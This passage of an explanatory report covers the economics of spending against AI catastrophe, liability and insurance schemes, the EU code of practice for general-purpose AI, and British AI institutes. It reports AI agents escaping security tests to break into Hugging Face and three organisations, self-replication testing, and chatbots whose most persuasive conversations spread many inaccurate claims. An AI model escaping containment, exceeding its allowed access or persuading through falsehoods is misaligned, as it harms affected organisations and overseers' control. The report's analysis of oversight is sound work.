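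The two effectiveness figures, both 50%, have the weakest support. Jones cites no engineering evidence for them and instead tries a wide range of values. The next table shows how much the choice of values matters. Jones published five of its nine answers, and the other four come from solving the same equation.

| Risk if nobody spends | A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 50% | 80% |
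|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% of GDP a year | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

Halving the risk in the baseline case roughly halves the recommended spending, and so does cutting the effectiveness of spending from 50% to 20%. Making both changes reduces the recommended spending to zero, because even the first dollar then buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Very effective spending can also lower the recommended amount, because a smaller budget is enough to achieve most of the possible risk reduction.

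### A problem with the ten years

The baseline answer fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $136,000 a person. If we replace GDP per person with $56,000 a year, the consumption figure Jones uses to set the value of life, the cost is still $88,000. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life.

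The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending, but it measures the value of life in years of consumption and, in effect, counts only one year of the consumption people give up. Counting all ten years lowers the baseline answer from 15.8% to zero, because the first dollar then buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. With the other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two medians from the survey of AI researchers, the answer is 8.3% of GDP a year.

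Very large budgets can still be justified after the correction, but only if the risk is higher than 1% or each dollar reduces it more than Jones assumed. In later slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. That could well be true if the first projects are much more effective than his curve implies, which is a question for engineers.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic about effectiveness. They propose measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect these measures to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, this would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, discounted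 at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion, well above the cost.

On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would reduce the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, under a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's figure of at least 0.1 points. The comparison is rough, since Shulman and Thornley cover three dangers and Jones covers one. Neither estimate rests on measured results. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours, and judge that their measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the plan costs more than it is worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. They argue that 0.5 points is a better guess, and that with this and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

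A rival model leaves out how effective the spending would be. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even at a risk of around 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome. Their figure is therefore the most society should pay for complete safety, which is not available.

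### From dangerous jobs to extinction

Workers' choices show how people value risks of around 1 in 10,000. The Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance says a constant value of life is "not appropriate for substantially larger risks", because people's money is limited. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, calculates how much the value falls. A person with $60,000 of wealth, whose choices about small risks imply a value of $10 million, would pay $990 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. The same person would pay about $48,000 to remove a 1 in 100 chance, less than half the $100,000 given by multiplying $10 million by the risk. Hammitt finds even $48,000 implausible, since a typical household with a similar income spends $54,000 a year in total.

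Jones's full model partly allows for this, because each dollar matters more to people as they have fewer left. He also tried a value of $5 million per life, which cut his published answer in half, to 8.3%. The objection is much weaker against modest programmes such as Shulman and Thornley's plan, which lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 2,000. Hammitt's average value is still $9.2 million per life for a reduction of 1 in 1,000.

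Extinction also differs in kind from an accident at work. A worker who takes a dangerous job can expect family and friends to survive, so the wage doesn't measure what their survival is worth. Hammitt notes that people may pay more to avoid risks that they dread or that could kill many at once. Psychologists can test whether they do, although people answering a questionnaire about human extinction have no experience of paying to avoid it.

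### The weight of future people

Jones leaves future people out of the baseline. When he adds a future population the size of today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American, the published spending figure rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. After the correction for the ten years, it rises from zero to about 5%, so whether to spend anything depends on the ethical choice to count future people.

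Anyone who counts future lives must choose a discount rate. Economists often discount future income by 3 to 5% a year. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, points out that at 5%, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, a conclusion few people would accept.

Shulman and Thornley reply that governments don't have to settle how much future lives count, because protecting people alive today already justifies much more spending. They add that a government that gave enormous weight to future people would have to demand sacrifices that voters would refuse. Their first argument depends on how effectively they think spending reduces the risk. On Jones's baseline figures, a government would still have to decide how much future lives count.

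### Why a company spends less

Even if everyone agreed on the right amount, a company would have reason to spend less. It pays the full cost of its safety work, while most of the benefit goes to others, including rivals, foreigners and future generations, an effect economists call an externality. Competition adds to the problem. In the interview with Gilson, Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each AI company keeps racing because it believes that slowing down alone would change little and that it is probably safer than its rivals.

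Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society, but may be worth almost nothing to the company. Strict liability could correct this by making the company pay for the harm it causes, even if nobody can prove it was careless. The safeguard would then save the company $10 billion in expected damages, so the company would buy it.

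But a company with $500 billion in assets can't lose more than $500 billion. The safeguard cuts its expected loss by only a thousandth of that, or $0.5 billion, so it won't spend $2 billion on the safeguard. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance can help because the insurer's money is also at stake. If the law requires $3 trillion of cover, and the insurer can check that the safeguard works, the fair premium falls by $3 billion and the company has a reason to spend the $2 billion.

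*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure against losses it will never pay. It reports strong evidence from cases of environmental damage that companies behave this way, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves outcomes.

No insurer sells $3 trillion of cover. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors for up to $50 million, while insurers put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The head of one specialist insurer said these developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover doesn't exist.

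Insurers can carry large losses that happen independently. An Aon executive quoted in AI Central's *The coverage gap* thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. The executive worries that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once. This is the common cause failure that reactor engineers worried about, and insurers need computer scientists to tell them how likely it is.

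### A liability proposal and its critics

American politicians have begun to draft AI liability laws. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) describes a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that includes strict liability for AI developers. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported in October that a House Democrat had proposed making it easier to sue developers. Easier lawsuits don't help, though, when the damages are more than any company could pay.

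*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) summarises and criticises a way round this limit proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that suggests a much larger one was possible, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a system steals $1 million, and experts persuade a jury that its behaviour carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The court would add $1 billion, which a large company can pay, so the threat might change what the company does beforehand.

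The critics object that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and may violate the constitutional right to due process. They also doubt that it would make companies more careful, because companies couldn't easily tell which precautions to take from a jury's guess about a disaster that never happened. Lawyers have to answer the first objection, while the second needs economists, who study how companies respond to uncertain penalties, and engineers, who would have to supply the 1 in 10,000 figure.

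*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours making the government the insurer of last resort and charging each developer a premium based on its risk. These premiums would show companies more directly what to fix, but only if officials can measure the risk accurately. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows from nuclear power, where the law capped liability. It would make developers strictly liable for defined critical accidents, cap that liability well above what they could pay, and require them to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce lawsuits and insurers' total exposure. The cap would make insurance easier to sell, but the risk of damage beyond it would give neither the company nor its insurer a financial reason to be careful.

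None of these schemes can deal with extinction, since no court, claimant or insurer would be left. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* acknowledges that no one could collect damages from a government either. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety research, which would raise funds before any disaster. But a careful company would pay the same tax per chip as a careless one, so governments would still need another way to make companies careful.

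## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: lawyers and computer scientists write rules together

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives AI companies legal duties meant to make them careful. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Every provider of such a model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four more duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk: testing the models for systemic risks, assessing and reducing those risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping the models secure.

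An engineer could not work from this list, because it leaves open how many tests are enough, who should run them and which result should stop a launch. The answers change within months and EU laws take years to amend, so legislators left them out of the Act and told the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to arrange for a code of practice. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies may also refuse to sign and prove compliance in some other way, but the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns that this could take more time and trouble.

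European lawmakers used to distrust letting companies help write rules. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis from early 2025, describes how they came to accept the practice through codes on hate speech in 2016 and disinformation in 2018. It argues that companies know the circumstances of their own products, so a regulator who involves them can get rules that suit those products.

### Who wrote it and who had the last word

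In the autumn of 2024 the AI Office appointed independent experts, 13 according to ActuIA's *AI Act*, to chair four working groups. Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory writes that the office considered expertise, independence, geography and gender in choosing them. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their fields as computer science, AI law and governance. Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group on technical measures against risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. The fourth group dealt with identifying and assessing risks.

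About 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, rights holders, campaigners and officials from member states.

| Text | Date | What the chairs did |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Set out the main considerations after a public consultation |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Clarified the first, added detail and worked on proportionality |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Streamlined and simplified the text |
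| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Cut detail on companies' risk frameworks and relied more on general principles |

The work was hurried. Participants had until 28 November to comment on the first draft, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* counts 354 written submissions. The chairs had three weeks to read them and publish a second draft. They also took questions in working group meetings, polled participants, and met model providers in separate workshops, with minutes for everyone else.

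The experts wrote the text, but the Commission decided its legal effect. The AI Office and a board of member states' representatives had to judge whether the code was adequate. If it was not, the Commission could write common rules instead. The Act as passed also let the Commission give the code "general validity", which it did not define. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests this could have made the code binding on companies that never signed. The Commission eventually found the code adequate and left it voluntary, and Anthropic is among the signatories, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, though Meta refused to sign.

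### The duty to let outsiders test

In early 2025, between the second and third drafts of the code, civil society groups wanted it to require external assessment of models. Companies wanted to assess their own models and argued that the code should add nothing to the Act's explicit requirements. A lawyer could defend either position, because one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions "internal or independent external testing".

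The campaigners got most of what they wanted. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the final requirement that signatories, besides running their own tests, "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". But an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. A company can skip the outside test if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption could matter a great deal, and the AI Office will have to judge whether a company looked hard enough.

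The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code's final text, includes a further duty that applies after release. Companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Someone who understands testing must have asked for that last item, because an evaluator with only the public version may measure how often the model refuses instead of what it can do. RAND's early study of attack planning had this weakness.

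Other clauses deal with lawyers' concerns. An "independent external" evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. The clauses also protect the company, because evaluators lose their immunity if they deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings as a threat.

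Statistical terms have also become legal terms. Tests must have internal validity, which the glossary explains with examples such as large enough samples and adequate statistical power. They must also have external validity, meaning that results can be used as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. The code includes human uplift studies among its suggested methods, so a company could now run a trial like Active Site's partly to meet a legal duty.

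### A number that a court can apply

The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A judge cannot apply this definition without a way to measure capability, and computer scientists do not agree on one. Legislators therefore chose the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP).

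Engineers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have four more duties, although the two versions would probably be very similar.

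The number is crude, but it suits lawyers because a company can work it out before training starts, a regulator can check it against records, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. The law also allows for mistakes. WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also decide from a model's data, test results and market reach that it has high-impact capabilities. Both procedures require the judgement about a model's capabilities that the number was supposed to avoid, so a regulator can use them for a few disputed models but not for hundreds.

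The experts who wrote the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the final text, they warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. For example, if the same budget buys twice as much computing every year, a developer who can afford 10²⁴ operations today will pass the threshold in a little over three years without getting any closer to the leaders.

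Better training methods cause the opposite error. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two years, and after that new models can have it without triggering the presumption. So a fixed threshold can become too low to pick out the leading companies and too high to cover new models with a particular dangerous ability. The Act's definition is about the leaders, but a biosecurity specialist would worry more about the second error, because a model that can help someone make a virus is no less dangerous once better models exist.

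The threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers, although much of models' ability now comes from reasoning at that stage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the Act covers "models" and not "systems", and raises the question of how the AI Office will allocate its scarce resources. The code partly makes up for these omissions by directing companies to consider the software around a model and the computing available when people use it, but only for models that the Act already covers.

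The chairs and vice-chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, adding thresholds based on capability, and publishing enforcement priorities. A capability threshold would match the law's purpose more closely. But someone would have to choose the tests and replace them as models improve, and models already outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. A company could also learn that it had new duties only after it had paid to train the model.

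Elsewhere the drafters used both fixed numbers and flexible terms. Companies must protect their models against outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access. A security engineer can test against that description and a court can apply it, but it does not specify whether the attackers have AI agents to help them, which makes a large difference in 2026. The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A duty defined this way keeps up with the technology, but a company may not know in advance what a judge will think the forefront was.

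### Too prescriptive and too vague

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that CCIA, a technology industry association, called the final code too prescriptive. The law firm Paul, Weiss said in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the final text had lost so much detail on risk frameworks that companies lacked clarity about what to include. These complaints can both be right, because the code fixes many procedures and deadlines but leaves companies to define the level of risk at which they would stop.

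In response to the first complaint, CSET says the chapter sets a minimum standard far beyond current industry practice and could improve that practice. AI Frontiers adds that several companies had published no safety framework. A code that only recorded what companies already did would have changed little, though CCIA's members can fairly ask why unelected experts should go further than the legislators did.

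Some members of the European Parliament objected that the Commission had not consulted them on the final text even though providers had seen it, IAPP reported. But Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

Civil society groups also have grounds to object to how the code selects risks. Each signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and harm to privacy or the environment are only examples that a company must consider when it decides which other risks to assess. The drafters can answer that the Act limits them to risks specific to the most advanced models, and that much weaker systems can discriminate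 too. That is a sound reading of the definition, but it leaves each company to decide whether such harms count.

The chairs and vice-chairs also thought the Commission had too few people to enforce the code. They wanted 100 staff in its AI safety unit and 200 for the whole Act, and warned that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which now exists, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The same announcement introduced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

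### The first enforcement case

The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the liability schemes that economists study, these fines do not require a victim to sue.

A test case had arrived days earlier, in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, an official said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

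In October, on the Scientific Panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the Commission had received their answers by 24 November. The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, whether any affected European companies, and how the two firms had changed their risk assessments. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

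### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 2(8) supports this reading, since it excludes research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

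It is hard to find a clause that states this. The closest one, which Stegmüller mentions in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, provides that testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. A company can answer that it meant to run only a closed test.

The Commission has a better argument if the company was already using the model for its own work. Months before the break-ins, Pistillo (2025) of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, set out this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The Act treats a company as putting an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. So a model that staff in Europe use to write code could be covered even if no customer can buy it.

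The same recital also supports the counterargument, because it exempts a model used for purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing on the market when it is essential to such a product. Whether an AI company's research use is essential in this way depends on how the company builds its products, which a lawyer would have to learn from its engineers.

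Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act does not define the term, so Pistillo borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research to develop a product is a separate category. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but one used to improve the company's products would not. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because some science is done on an enormous scale, as at CERN's particle collider, and a purely scientific finding about AI may end up in the next product.

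These distinctions matter in the OpenAI case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Article 2(8) gives a provider much less protection if it was testing a model already on sale, because the exclusion covers only what happens before release.

Bloomberg's sources describe another approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission would argue that the companies had not properly assessed what their models might do, and it would not have to show that the Act governed the test itself. The code requires this assessment throughout a model's life, including development before release. The approach still works only for models that the Act covers, and the companies can reply that agreeing to follow a voluntary code cannot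 widen the law.

The answer also affects what regulators find out. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that it may not require companies to report future incidents. If a court reads the research exemption broadly, the Commission may hear about the next escape only if the company decides to report it.

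## British government institutes for AI security, economics and biosecurity

The British government funded research institutes that cannot make rules, whereas the EU turned its AI Act into duties for companies. Britain began in 2023 with one institute that covered many fields. In 2026 it announced two more, for economics and biosecurity.

| | AI Security Institute | AI Economics Institute | AI Biosecurity Lab |
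|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Status | Inside government, under the prime minister's office since July 2026 | Inside government, founded by the Treasury and the science department | Independent non-profit |
| Main work | Testing AI models and their safeguards | Measuring effects on jobs, productivity and growth | Using AI to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines |
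| Public money | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million | An extra £23 million over three years | £100 million |
| What companies provide | Early access to models | Data on how people use AI | Up to £200 million in credits and other support |

### Many fields in one institute

The AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and opened in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

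The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: cyber attacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, loss of control over AI systems, damage to society from their widespread use, and influence over people. Other teams attack companies' safeguards to test them, or check whether the institute's own measurements are sound.

Most of this work needs more than one kind of specialist. To study loss of control, researchers draw fault trees like those that Rasmussen's team drew for reactors. They then break a dangerous ability into smaller skills and test each one. For example, they wrote 50 tasks to check whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. For hacking, the institute puts cybersecurity and AI experts in one team, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. It also plans to include its research on influence in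 its cyber threat models, since attackers often get into a system by deceiving its users.

The AI Security Institute's team for chemical and biological risks calls itself "unusually interdisciplinary" in an August 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The team has virologists, bacteriologists, machine learning engineers, behavioural scientists and people who have worked on weapons policy for years. The person hired must be strong in both machine learning and computational biology, and will judge whether a model's success on a computer would carry over to a laboratory.

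Such people are expensive to hire, and most of the institute's offers for this post are between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £74,605 is civil service salary and the rest is a "technical allowance". Unlike the Oxford institute, which spent years fighting its host's hiring rules, this institute has an official way around its host's pay rules. Even so, many of its staff took a pay cut to leave companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

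The science department (DSIT) reported that by 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute usually gets these models before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that develop them.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for AI, and Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year, close to the annual budget of about £66 million that Mint reports. Mint puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, which would give the institute another £40 million a year if spread evenly over the last three years of the period.

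### An experiment on political persuasion

One of the institute's studies combined psychology, political science and computer science to measure how well chatbots change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers worked at the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Science* published their results in December 2025.

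Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The 707 issues were balanced between left and right. Conversations could last from two to ten turns, and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of participants who talked to a persuading model and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

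The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The fields depended on each other most in the second experiment. Surveys in the first had measured how much each conversation changed a participant's opinion, so the computer scientists could use the conversations as training data. They tried two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In reward modelling, a separate model learned to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This training let the psychologists test more than the chatbots that companies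 had already built.

| Change to the chatbot | Persuasion, in points | Share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training (open models) | +1.8 | Higher in larger models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, which could be luck | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
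| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that even a hundredfold increase in computing would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o over seven months added more, and the two versions are probably the same size and differ in their later training. The reward model also raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any company's safeguards.

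Established persuasion techniques did not do well. The team gave the models eight instructions, most of them from research on how people persuade each other. One was moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and another was deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Both were less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best and raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Using personal information about the participant, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points.

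Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The team used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots most persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the 500 conversations that the team predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. So participants in the most persuasive conversations heard six or seven false claims on average instead of one, and about three times as many true ones.

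Falsehoods do not necessarily persuade better than facts. When the team told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute's own summary, suggests that a model that keeps producing claims may run out of reliable ones.

The team randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, and a model told to use evidence may also change its tone or sound more confident. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across the instructions was 0.76, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99. Two professional fact-checkers largely agreed with the AI model's accuracy ratings, but they checked only 198 messages, all from the older GPT-4o.

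The participants were also taking part in a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot, so the effect on a real election could be much smaller. But when people do have such conversations, an AI may persuade them more than a human would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters who included four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

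### Linking company data to tax records

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the AI Economics Institute in a lecture in March 2026, as AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*, published in June 2026, describes a small team of civil servants, economists and other researchers, modelled on the AI Security Institute. Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, chairs the institute, which took over the science department's Future of Work Unit. It provides evidence for policy but does not set policy.

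The AI Economics Institute explains in its prospectus that current estimates mostly cover which tasks AI might be able to do. They leave out how many firms use AI for those tasks and what happens to the staff. Forecasts of the wider economy therefore rest on untested assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and where displaced workers will go.

No single organisation has the data to test those assumptions. In an invented example, firms that use AI heavily cut their junior staff from 10,000 to 9,000 in a year, while similar firms that barely use it go from 10,000 to 9,600. An AI company can see which firms use its product but not their payrolls. The tax authority can see the payrolls but not which firms use AI, so it finds only a 7% fall across all the firms. An economist who links the two sets of records can see that junior staff fell by 10% at the heavy users and 4% at the rest, a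 difference of 600 jobs. Some of that difference may have other causes, since a firm that already planned to cut staff has more reason to buy AI, but economists can't investigate this without the linked records.

Johnson wants to join data from companies and AI developers to tax records and the official register of businesses, according to HeadTopics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. This is still a plan, and the founding paper commits the institute only to exploring with the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics what data researchers could use. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, have agreed to share information about their use of AI. A DSIT press release from the same day, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, puts the number of companies at more than 30.

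Companies that volunteer may be unusually proud of how they treat their staff. The tax records also cover firms that did not volunteer, so the economists can check how typical the volunteers are.

### A biosecurity lab and its funding

The government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026. Its founding document, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, says the lab will first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Unlike the AI Security Institute, which tests whether AI could help an attacker, the lab will use AI for defence.

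The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. The government hopes philanthropists will add to the lab's public funding. Its public partners include the agencies for human health, animal health and defence science, which already work together in a network of national biosecurity centres. The lab will help the medicines regulator prepare for medicines designed by AI.

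OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI for biology, will provide models and expertise.

News reports give conflicting figures for the public money, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) settles most of the conflicts. A National AI Biosecurity Initiative will get £165 million, with £100 million for the lab and £65 million for monitoring diseases and developing treatments and other countermeasures. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg story republished by an Indian newspaper, gives the same numbers in euros. This is a misprint for pounds, since the story converts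 100 million into $134 million, which fits pounds and not euros. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* gives the lab £200 million, apparently because it treats the companies' credits as government investment, but the article itself has the right figure.

The Treasury's announcement gives the AI Economics Institute's funding as both £10 million a year and an additional £23 million over three years, which is less than £8 million a year. Both figures can be right if the institute already had about £7 million for those three years, but the Treasury does not explain the difference.

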